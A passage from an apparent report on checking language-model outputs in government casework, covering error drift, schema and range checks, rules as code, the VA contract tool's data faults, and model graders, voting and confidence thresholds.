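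Microsoft Research's later note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human oversight. According to the note, current production systems can reduce the damage with "verification loops, orchestration, and domain-specific tooling". This is plausible, since even a simple program can detect that a ledger's total has changed. But Microsoft sells AI products, and the note gives no measurements of such systems.

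Newer models have replaced the ones in the test, though there seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for them yet. They probably do better, given that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 interactions and GPT-5.4, from 16 months later, scored 71.5.

### Why error rates change over time

A system's error rate a few months after launch may differ from the rate the agency measured before launch, even if nobody at the agency has changed anything.

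#### The same input can give different outputs

The software that runs a language model often picks each piece of text partly at random. If it picks a different piece early in a summary, the rest of the summary may differ too. Developers can have the software always pick the most likely piece, but tiny rounding differences in the calculation can still change which piece it picks when two are almost equally likely.

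METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has run the same agents on the same tasks several times. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all the runs had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. The results are fairly stable, but in about one case in six the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

In a government system, two people with identical letters could get different results. If the agency hasn't kept the original output, a developer investigating a complaint may run the letter again, get the right answer and wrongly conclude that the system works.

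#### Suppliers replace their models

Many agencies use a model that runs on a supplier's servers. When the supplier retires it, the agency has to switch to another model, which may respond differently to the same prompt. Models now change quickly. In *Models*, a ranking by the research organisation Epoch AI, the top ten models at one point had all been released between March and September 2026.

A newer model is usually better overall, but it can be worse at a particular job. In the DELEGATE-52 results, GPT-5 scored higher than the older GPT-4.1 after two interactions but slightly lower after 20. An agency that tested both models over only two interactions would have expected GPT-5 to improve its results.

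*gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, an article by the AI data company Toloka, describes another possible case. GPT-5.6 scored lower on a fixed set of tasks, with the same rules, tools and marking, even though it checked the record more often. Toloka considers nine possible explanations, so the drop may not be due to the model itself.

Keeping an old model avoids these surprises but misses later improvements. The Veterans Affairs contract tool, for example, used an older model that could process only a small fraction of the text that newer models could.

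#### Someone edits the prompt

The prompt is part of the input for every document, so a small edit can affect all of them. In a three-step version of their maths test, Bu and colleagues changed the instruction for one step and kept the model, problems and other steps the same. With one wording, the step restated the problem in prose and kept the relationships between the quantities, while with the other it listed only the quantities and the question. Hiding the original problem from later steps lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 4.5 points with the first wording and 36.5 points with the second.

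Editing a prompt for tidier output could cause a similar loss. If the prompt asks for "a list of all amounts in the letter", the model might correctly return 600 and 150 but not pass on to the next step that 600 is the monthly rent and 150 is what the woman can afford. In the maths test, the loss fell from 36.5 to 7.0 points when the researchers kept the list format but also asked for "every relationship stated between them".

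#### The computers that run the model change

Suppliers run their models on many computers and often change the hardware and software. A fault in either can send requests to the wrong version of the model, cut off part of the input or cause calculation errors. The model keeps the same name and still returns fluent text, so the agency may see no sign of a problem.

A set-up can affect results even when nothing in it is faulty. *RAMP* (2026) used two set-ups, with different chips, numerical precision and image preparation, to test a small model that answers questions about images. Changing the method for reading off the model's answers lowered accuracy by 14.4 points on one set-up and 20.2 on the other. The study did not test the three differences separately, so the chips may have contributed little to this gap. In the maths test by Bu and colleagues, switching to another type of graphics chip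 changed one result by only half a point.

#### The documents change

A system can also get worse because the documents it receives change, even if the model, the prompt and the computers stay the same. An agency may redesign a form, start to accept phone photos, or receive a new kind of claim, as Veterans Affairs did after the 2022 law on toxic exposures. The original test measured the error rate on the old documents, which may not match the rate on the new ones.

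The DELEGATE-52 results suggest how large the effect could be, because the researchers varied the length of the documents but kept the same model. In a single round trip, GPT-5.4 lost less than 3 per cent of the content of 1,000-token documents, but about 10 per cent of the content of 10,000-token documents. If a new rule required applicants to attach their full medical history, an agency could see a similar increase in errors without changing its system, and would notice only if someone kept comparing samples of the output with the original documents.

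## Checks made by ordinary software

A deterministic check is a test by ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same input, such as a test of whether a date exists. Once a developer has written one, running it on another million records takes very little computing power.

The table lists six such checks, starting with those that reveal least about whether a value is true. The examples come from the invented letter from the woman who left hospital and moved to 14 Mill Road.

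| Check | An error it stops | An error it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | A rent of "about six hundred" | A rent of 500 instead of 600 | Writing the schema |
| Constrained decoding | The same, before the model writes it | The same | Slower output, and limits on the schema |
| Range and cross-field rules | A date of birth later than the moving date | 8 May instead of 3 May | Expert time and false alarms |
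| Control totals and duplicate counts | 1,000 letters in, 990 records out | One wrong value in one record | Tracing the cause of an alarm |
| Matching values to the source | A phone number that isn't in the letter | The old address instead of the new one | Longer output |
| Comparison with an authoritative record | A misread date of birth | A mistake in the official record | Access to the record |

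### Schema validation

A validator compares the model's output with the schema. It can reject output that isn't valid JSON, lacks a required field, has text in place of a number, or contains a category outside a fixed list, such as ICE's list for tips. The software can then prompt the model again or send the document to a person.

A validator catches more errors when its schema is stricter. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarised shift logs for the next crew. Every summary was valid JSON, so a check for valid JSON alone would have accepted them all, but none had content in every required section. A schema that required at least one entry in each section would have rejected them.

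Even the strictest schema controls only the form of a value. It contains nothing about the document, so it cannot show whether the value is true. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between fitting the schema and being correct in 21 models. On written texts, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.97 per cent of the time, but the model scored only 48.6 per cent for getting the whole record right.

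The best model for each kind of material got 83.0 per cent of values right from written texts, 67.2 per cent from scanned documents and 23.7 per cent from meeting transcripts. In one meeting, people discussed a product for customers aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded "25 to 35".

Strict marking explains part of these low scores. A model got no credit for writing "USA" instead of "United States", or for listing the right items in the wrong order. With partial credit for matching words, the best score on transcripts rises to 46.4 per cent. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. But every model received an accurate transcript, and in practice speech recognition would add errors.

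### Constrained decoding

A validator finds a malformed output after the model has written it, while constrained decoding prevents the model from writing it. Before the model picks each piece of text, software works out which pieces could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If *p* is the original probability of an allowed piece and *Z* is the total probability of all the allowed pieces, then

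new probability = *p* / *Z*

Suppose the letter doesn't mention the rent, so the correct value is null. The table shows invented probabilities for the next piece of text under two schemas.

| Next piece | No constraint | Schema allows a number or null | Schema allows only a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | 45% | 75% | 0% |
| "about" | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 15% | 25% | 100% |

In the middle column, *Z* is 0.6, and the chance of the correct answer rises from 45 to 75 per cent. In the last column, the model has to invent a rent, so developers should allow null in every field that a document might leave out.

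*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proved that a constraint cannot make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the schema allows that answer. This follows from the formula because *Z* is never more than 1, so dividing by it cannot lower a probability.

However, the proof counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong, even if a person would accept it. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives the example of a model that would put a comma in a number. If software blocks the comma, the model may write 890000 instead, a valid number with the wrong value. The constraint can therefore hide an error that software could otherwise have detected, because the comma would have caused a format error.

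#### Do format constraints harm the content?

Researchers disagree about whether requiring JSON makes models perform worse, partly because they compare different things. Some compare models answering freely in prose with models that must put their whole answer, including their reasoning, into JSON, and find that models often do worse in JSON. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models are most at risk. They may need to write out intermediate steps, and a schema can force those steps into fields designed for software.

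*The Format Tax* (2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, using questions that models had answered correctly in free text. The models got 24.1 per cent of these wrong when the prompt asked for a structured format and 25.9 per cent wrong when software also enforced it, so most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for the format.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with open models of up to 32 billion parameters. With the same prompt and format, constrained models did at least as well as unconstrained ones. The gains were largest, up to 17.4 per cent, when the constraint included something known about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. The tasks were word puzzles and maths problems with only one or two output fields, much simpler than most government forms.

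Singh and colleagues found that schema enforcement had little effect on the accuracy of extraction. When they turned it on for three models working from meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

Large schemas cause more trouble. In the test by Ferguson and colleagues, the providers' structured output modes reduced the share of valid outputs, and every provider rejected the schema for résumés. Without these modes, 62 per cent of the résumé outputs had been valid. But the modes helped OpenAI's models with research papers, for which the models had often returned nothing. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields rose from 6.2 to 51.0 per cent, and GPT-5's from zero to 32.3 per cent.

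Enforcing the output format may be most useful for very small models, which an agency might run on its own computers. *VAREX* (2026), a test of extraction from documents, found that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters failed mainly because of formatting. One model with 2 billion parameters scored 91.5 per cent on the documents for which its output was correctly formatted.

An agency can avoid much of the loss by letting the model draft its answer without the constraint, then applying the constraint in a second step that puts the draft into the schema. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) tested this on school maths problems. The share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.4 to 73.9 per cent for one with 1.5 billion. The second step adds computing time.

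On this evidence, constrained decoding is a reasonable default for short schemas that allow null values. For long or deeply nested schemas, an agency should first compare results with and without it, counting wrong values as well as format failures.

### Range and cross-field rules

A range rule sets limits for one field, such as requiring a monthly rent to be between 50 and 5,000. A cross-field rule compares several fields. For example, a patient's discharge date cannot be earlier than the admission date, and the net amount on an invoice plus the tax must equal the total. The invoice rule would catch the error if a model read a tax of 2.32 as 4.32, as long as it read the other two amounts correctly.

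Some reference numbers have a built-in cross-check. In an international bank account number, two digits depend on all the others, so a program can detect any single misread digit.

These rules cannot show which of two plausible values is correct, such as 3 May or 8 May. Someone who knows the work also has to write them and keep them up to date, and they hold up some genuine cases. If the model puts a weekly rent of 150 in the monthly field, a minimum of 200 would catch the error, but it would also stop the case of every tenant who pays 150 a month.

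### Control totals and duplicate counts

Some faults are hard to see without looking at many records together. A control total is a figure that should stay the same from one step to the next. For example, the number of records produced should match the number of letters received. Control totals can also work within a single document. If a payment schedule states that it has 300 rows and the model returns 80, software can detect that rows are missing. If the document doesn't state a total, the software needs another way to count the rows.

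A duplicate count shows how often each value occurs. Thousands of people may correctly receive the same flat-rate benefit, so developers need a different alarm level for each field.

Counts can also reveal that days and months have been swapped, because every swapped date that software accepts as valid falls between the 1st and the 12th of the month.

A misread house number in one record would not affect any of these figures. An alarm shows that a batch has a problem but does not necessarily identify it, so a developer has to investigate while the whole batch is on hold.

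### Matching values to the source

A developer can ask the model to return each value with the exact passage it came from. Software then searches the document for that passage and checks that the passage contains the value. If the model invents a phone number, it also has to invent a passage containing that number, and the search will fail.

The software has to allow for differences in format, or it will reject correct values, such as 2026-05-03 in the field where the letter has "3 May". If it allows too much difference, it will accept wrong values.

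A value can pass this check and still be wrong. The woman's old address is in the letter too, so the model can quote it correctly and put it in the wrong field. If the OCR software has already changed 14 Mill Road to 41 Mill Road, the quote will match the text, but both will be wrong. Omissions also pass, because an empty field has no passage to look up.

A record with 20 fields needs up to 20 quotes. These lengthen the output, and models make more mistakes in longer outputs. But the quotes let an official who reviews the record go straight to the relevant line of the letter.

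### Comparison with an authoritative record

Software can compare an extracted value with an authoritative record, which is the official source of a fact, such as a population register or a contract database. This can catch an error whatever its cause, even when the model correctly copied an outdated document. In the financial reports described earlier, making this comparison after every step removed most of the planted errors that would otherwise have survived.

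The software needs a key, such as a contract number, to find the right record. If the model misreads the key, the software may retrieve a different contract, so it should also compare a second detail, such as the supplier's name. The official record may itself be wrong or out of date.

New information is harder to check. The woman wrote to report a change of address, so her letter should differ from the agency's records. An address register can confirm that 14 Mill Road exists, but number 41 probably exists as well, so this check may not catch swapped digits.

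The agency also needs legal permission and a technical connection to use another body's records, and staff have to resolve the mismatches.

### Applying the checks to the Veterans Affairs contracts

Four simple checks could have exposed the main data faults in the VA contract tool.

| Fault | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model received only the first 10,000 characters | Compare the length of the document with the length of the text sent | Mark the record as incomplete and block the verdict |
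| A contract with every field "not found" still got a verdict | Count the fields that have a value | Send the contract to a person |
| About 1,100 contracts had a value of $34 million | Count how often each amount occurs | Stop the batch and alert the developer |
| Values were wrong or outdated | Look up the contract number in USASpending | Use the official value |

The coverage check in the first row might have stopped so many contracts that the tool became useless. That would have been valuable, because it would have shown that the model could not read enough of each contract to judge it. The developer could then have split the contracts into parts, found a model that accepted longer inputs, or given the work to people.

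A count of duplicate values would have caught the $34 million entries, because unrelated contracts rarely have exactly the same value. Even an alarm set at 100 repeats would have gone off. A range rule would have missed them, because some government contracts are that large.

The tool did not look up the values in USASpending. Waldo Jaquith, who used to oversee IT contracting at the Treasury, told ProPublica that the people behind the tool were looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

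None of the four checks tests the model's verdict on a contract. Software can use USASpending data to confirm what a contract costs, but not whether a hospital could manage without it. The model flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA staff could easily take over. Cary Coglianese, a professor who studies governments' use of AI, told ProPublica that such a judgement requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and the staff available.

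### Dividing the work between software and model

If software can look up a fact, it can also enter that fact directly in the record, so the model has no chance to get it wrong. The model then handles only the parts that need judgement. Microsoft rebuilt its shift-log prototype this way.

The team listed every output field in a spreadsheet and asked whether its value already existed in the input. For over half the fields it did, including times, entry numbers and the severity levels that operators had assigned. Other fields needed interpretation, such as whether a problem was still active. The exercise took a few hours, and the team used the list to design a system with four passes:

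1. Software copies all the existing values into the summary and puts the events in order.
2. The model decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills only the fields that need interpretation. Each answer carries the number of the log entry.
3. Software combines the two, always taking the copied fields from the original log. If the model has returned a different value for one of them, the software ignores it and records the discrepancy.
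4. The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to the log entries that support it.

The model can therefore make a bad judgement, but it cannot change a time or a severity level.

Microsoft tested the system on 15 synthetic logs. The share of summaries with content in every required section rose from zero to 47 per cent. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The team then had the software note in each empty section what it had examined and that it had found nothing, which raised the share to 73 per cent and finally to 100 per cent.

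That result shows that no section is blank, but not that the contents are right. Microsoft gives no figure for the accuracy of the model's judgements and describes the fourth pass as the least validated. The notes could make an omission harder to spot. If the model misses a follow-up task, the summary will contain a note that the system reviewed the log and found none, which is more reassuring than a blank space.

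Shift logs also suit this design because much of their content is already in named fields. A handwritten letter contains less that software can copy, although an agency's own systems may already hold the sender's reference number, previous address and rent. For the contract tool, software could have taken the contract number, value and supplier from USASpending and given the model the full text with a single question about patient care. This would have removed the $34 million entries but not fixed the vague definition of patient care.

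### Rules as code

An agency can also use a model before any cases arrive. The model turns a law or policy into a program, people review and test the program, and ordinary software then applies it to each case. This approach is called rules as code, though people have long written such programs without AI. Two people with the same facts always get the same result, and a reviewer can read the rule that produced it. But an error in the program affects everyone the rule applies to.

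Writing these programs by hand is expensive. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US tax agency's Direct File system cost $16 million and took more than two years to build.

The program still needs facts about each case. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), a model translates the facts of a tax case into logical statements, and a program then calculates the tax. If the model gets a fact wrong, the program applies the correct rule to the wrong fact, so the extracted data needs the same checks as before.

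#### Experiments with benefits rules

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a 2025 report by researchers at Georgetown University, describes experiments with the US programmes SNAP, which helps people buy food, and Medicaid, which pays for health care. In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template with the SNAP rules of Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got none of the income and asset limits right when it relied on its training alone, but got almost every rule right when software also gave it relevant passages from the official manuals.

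One exception was how long Georgia approves benefits for. The researchers' document collection lacked the relevant text, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the field empty.

GPT-4o did much worse when it had to write a working program. The researchers gave it Georgia's policy on which SNAP applicants must register for work and tried three methods.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A short prompt | The program ran unreliably and gave incorrect results |
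| A detailed prompt with eight steps | The program ran and was partly correct |
| A chain of a summary, an outline of the logic and then code | The program did not run |

Each step in the chain lost details that the next one needed. The outline exempted every carer from registration, although the policy requires a check on whether they look after a child under six or an incapacitated person. The final program also crashed because it used information it had never collected. A developer would notice the crash but might fix it without noticing that the program exempted too many carers.

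This was a single small task with a model that is now old. The researchers judged the code by hand and had no test cases from policy experts.

#### Newer models and tax forms

Newer models do far better, at least on US tax forms. Han and colleagues had models write a small function for each cell of a form. Software then ran the resulting program on sample returns with known answers, and the model revised the code. The final test used separate returns written by accountants. The table shows the share of 2025 returns that were completely correct.

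| Model | Model calculates each return, with web search | First version of the program | After general debugging | After repairing individual cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

Judging by the percentages, the first column covers a different number of returns from the others, so the comparison is approximate. Every model still did much better with a tested program than when it calculated each return itself.

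Fixing a program can also introduce new errors. GPT-6's first program got everything right on 2024 returns, but general debugging reduced its score to 86.3 per cent. An agency therefore needs to repeat all its tests after each change.

Tests also leave parts of a program unexamined. The sample returns used for repairs covered over 90 per cent of the cells but only 44 per cent of the branches, which are the alternative paths through a rule, such as those for married and single taxpayers. To look for hidden errors, Han and colleagues used an AI tool to compare 50 cells from Claude Opus 5.5's program with a reference program for every possible input. The tool proved that 43 were equivalent. Six of the other seven had errors in Claude's code. For the seventh, the error was in the reference program, which used $400,000 instead of $200,000 for some widowed taxpayers.

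Tax forms are also easier to turn into code than most laws, because the authorities write them as step-by-step instructions for the public.

#### Programs and tests that share a mistake

A program can pass every test and still be wrong if the person who wrote the expected answers misread the law in the same way. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) avoided this problem by comparing programs' results with 10,901 annual disclosures in which Korean companies stated whether they counted as small or medium-sized.

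Bae's own program matched 83 to 86 per cent of the disclosures at first, and 89 to 90 per cent once it included one transitional provision. That provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The provision is in the notes at the end of an amendment, so a model or reviewer who reads only the main text of the law would miss it.

Bae also had four models write programs from selections of the relevant law, some better than others. For three of the models, a better selection seemed to improve the programs less when Bae judged them by the disclosures than by a personal reading of the law, though part of this difference comes from how Bae set up the comparison.

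An agency could run a new program on cases it has already decided and examine the differences. Past decisions contain mistakes too, so a difference shows only that someone should look at the case.

Comparing a program with a second one written for the same rules can also reveal errors. Researchers who rewrote France's family benefit rules in Catala, a programming language for law, found a fault in existing software, but accounts differ on which program had it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) places it in the benefits agency's own system. According to Bae, the new program matched the official calculator and exposed a missing rule in OpenFisca, a separate tool.

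Some rules cannot be written as code because they require judgement. German rules on the minimum number of treatments a hospital must perform depend partly on whether there are "justified substantial doubts". A program can compare a hospital's numbers with the minimum, but an official has to decide whether doubts are justified.

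## Checks by a second model and by confidence scores

Ordinary software cannot detect that "Change of address" is the wrong queue for a letter about unpaid rent. Developers often use language models again to check such judgements or to estimate how likely they are to be right. The table shows four ways to do this for the invented letter.

| Method | Steps | A person gets the letter if |
|---|---|---|
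| Grading by a second model | A second model receives the letter, the chosen queue and marking instructions, and returns a verdict with a reason | The verdict is "fail" |
| Repeated runs | The same model processes the letter five times, partly at random, and software counts the answers | Fewer than four runs agree |
| Voting | Several different models choose a queue, and software takes the most common choice | The vote is close |
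| Confidence score | Software gives the choice a score from 0 to 1 and compares it with a threshold | The score is below the threshold |

The system abstains when it withholds its output and leaves the letter to a person. None of the four methods needs an authoritative record, so an agency can use them where it has nothing to compare an answer with.

### Grading by a second model

A grader, which researchers often call an "LLM judge", can find an error only if it receives the evidence that reveals it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this with AI agents working in simulated health records. The study used 416 copies of correct runs, each with one planted fault, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open models then graded the originals and the copies separately.

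Graders that saw only the agent's final answer wrongly flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs. When a fault didn't change the answer, they flagged the faulty copy of a run no more often than the original. When they saw the full record of what the agent did and read, they caught 84 per cent of the faults on average and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the correct runs. A grader for asylum summaries would likewise need the whole interview transcript.

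Even with the full record, the graders caught only 49 per cent of the faults in which the agent misreported a value, the type closest to an extraction error. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine with a statement that the value contradicted the record. False alarms are also a problem when faults are rare. If 1 per cent of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest grader's warnings would be correct.

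A rule-based program caught 71 per cent of the faults and a majority vote of the graders caught 87 per cent. Together they caught 97 per cent, because they missed different faults. The program found every skipped test but no wrong medical codes, while the vote found all the wrong codes.

Graders did much worse in some other tests with planted errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) put 145 errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results, into 55 research manuscripts. Two open models found 12.1 per cent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 per cent when told to cross-check the manuscript. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), graders marked copies of a project with seven different planted errors. Only fabricated data lowered the mark substantially,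 and a false main finding in the headline did not. However, a small deduction doesn't show that a grader missed an error, because the grader may have noticed it and deducted little.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) found that graders' scores generally tracked increases in factual error less closely than scores from methods that check an answer sentence by sentence. Laban and colleagues found that generic measures, including a GPT-5.4 grader, explained at most 25 per cent of the variance in the DELEGATE-52 test's own score.

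Omissions are especially hard for graders to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of clinical notes, with a single error in one note of each pair. Eight grader designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the notes apart when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the instructions and combining votes did not solve the problem.

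Fox and colleagues then developed a multi-stage procedure, which caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the notes without one. A single prompt written by an optimising program caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. Both missed omissions where a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

Graders can do well on narrower tasks. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions with official answers, a grader agreed with human raters on 88.3 per cent of GPT-4o's responses. It passed about one in 31 of the responses the raters considered wrong, and when it disagreed with them, it was usually too strict. A grader for a government system may not have an official answer to work from.

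### Repeated runs

If the "3" in "3 May" is smudged, five runs of the model might return 3 May three times and 8 May twice. Repeated runs are good at catching unstable answers like this one. But if the smudged 3 looks clearly like an 8, all five runs may return 8 May, and their agreement will make the wrong date seem more reliable.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often this kind of confident error occurs on difficult science and maths questions. It used 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computing course, with 50 runs per question. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of runs in 77 per cent of cases. That answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases.

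Some of the agreement came from the multiple-choice format, because the models tended to avoid option D regardless of what it said. The questions were also far harder than reading an address, so the error rate does not apply to government forms. But newer models can have the same weakness. In a smaller check on 48 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong in 36 per cent of the cases where its runs largely agreed.

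Agreement between runs was more useful for saving computing time. When Ding simulated stopping the runs as soon as they reached a consensus, the system needed 60 per cent fewer runs without making more errors.

### Voting between models

Suppose three models each choose the wrong queue for 10 per cent of letters. If their errors are independent, two or more models will be wrong on 2.8 per cent of letters. If they all make the same mistakes on the same letters, a majority vote will be wrong on 10 per cent, the same as one model alone.

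Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for cases between these extremes when there are two checkers. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Then

share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

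If one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims and a second accepts 5 per cent, both accept 0.5 per cent of false claims when their errors are independent. The share rises to 5 per cent if the first checker also makes every mistake that the second one makes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, which is within the range of averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, the share is about 2.5 per cent, five times the figure for independent errors.

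#### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models. They counted how often a pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
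| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Mistakes were more likely to match between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that graders give higher scores to models similar to themselves. If an agency upgrades both its main model and its grader, it will probably have fewer errors, but the grader may miss a larger share of those that remain.

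Later studies measured what this does to a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. For each of the 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

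effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On a second set of items, the vote scored 77.7 per cent and the best model 84.2 per cent.

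The majority was still wrong more often when the models disagreed. Kohli's figures imply that it was right on 63 per cent of those items, compared with 91 per cent of the items where the models were unanimous. An agency could therefore send split votes to a person, but this would have missed the 29 errors among the 319 unanimous verdicts. People also disagree on many of the items, so these error rates are probably higher than for routine letters.

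The correct answer can also lose the vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of the models it tested was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

Choosing between models' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. No method of choosing between their answers could therefore have scored above 94.8 per cent.

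#### Does it help to mix model families?

Developers often choose a grader from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, using simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell whether each model treated a claim as true.

Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of classifier, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. For another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so an agency would do better to test particular pairs on its own documents than to choose a grader by its maker.

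### Confidence scores and thresholds

A confidence score can come from the probabilities the model assigned to its text, from the model's rating of its own answer, from agreement between repeated runs, or from a program that combines several signals. The system accepts outputs that score at or above a set threshold and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

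Suppose a model sorts 10,000 letters and puts 700 in the wrong queue. The table shows invented results for different thresholds.

| Threshold | Letters accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% | 700 | 7.0% |
| 0.60 | 9,500 | 95% | 500 | 5.3% |
| 0.85 | 8,000 | 80% | 200 | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 5,000 | 50% | 50 | 1.0% |

At a threshold of 0.60, staff check 500 letters, of which 200, or two in five, are in the wrong queue. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 gives them 3,000 more letters to check, of which only 150, or one in 20, are in the wrong queue. The remaining 50 errors have scores of 0.95 or above, and staff would have to read many more correctly sorted letters to find them.

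Scores like these are most useful for deciding which cases people should review first. If staff have time to review only 500 letters, the 500 with the lowest scores contain 200 errors, while a random 500 would contain about 35.

Confidence scores can help catch errors only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested several scores on fields that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices, about a quarter of them wrongly. Each score was judged by the chance that it ranks a correct field above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's probabilities reached 0.71, its ratings of its own answers 0.69, and agreement between five runs 0.74.

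A program that combined 40 signals reached 0.93. Many of the signals concerned the page, such as how clearly the OCR software had read the relevant words. These help because a model can assign a high probability to a word it copied from a bad scan, even when the word is wrong. The program also compared the answers to two prompts, one that asked for each field and one that asked what the document contained. If only the first prompt returned a value, the model might have invented it to fill the field. Kumar works for a software company and tested the program on only 267 fields, so the exact figures are uncertain.

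### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, about 90 per cent of the letters with a score of 0.9 should be in the correct queue. The cost-based threshold for urgent tips needs calibrated scores.

Good calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking. If all 10,000 letters in the example had a score of 0.93, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 93 per cent of the letters are in the correct queue. But they would not help staff choose which letters to check.

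Developers can use cases with known answers to recalibrate confidence scores, replacing each score with the share of similar cases that the model got right. In Kumar's test, one such method reduced the average gap between score and accuracy from 20 to 3 percentage points and barely changed the ranking.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses scores to produce a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The developer first chooses *α*, the share of misses to allow. With *α* at 10 per cent and 99 letters whose correct queue is known, the procedure for routing is:

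1. For each of the 99 letters, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct queue. A high result means that the model gave it little probability.
2. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. With *n* letters, this is number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Suppose the 90th result is 0.8.
3. For each new letter, return every queue for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.8. These are the queues with a probability of at least 20 per cent.

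If the model gives the invented letter a 55 per cent chance of belonging in "Change of address" and a 35 per cent chance of belonging in "Financial hardship", the set contains both categories. Software can then send the letter and both suggestions to a person.

The set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − *α* if new cases resemble the calibration cases. If they do, the new letter's result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce larger and less useful sets.

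The guarantee applies to all letters together, so it can hold even when the sets often miss the right queue for a smaller group. If 10 per cent of letters are handwritten, the sets could contain the right queue for 95 per cent of typed letters but only 45 per cent of handwritten ones, and still reach 90 per cent overall.

It doesn't limit selective risk either. Suppose half the letters get a set with only one queue, and software routes those automatically. All the misses could fall in that half, and then 20 per cent of the automatic decisions would be wrong.

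#### Setting an error budget

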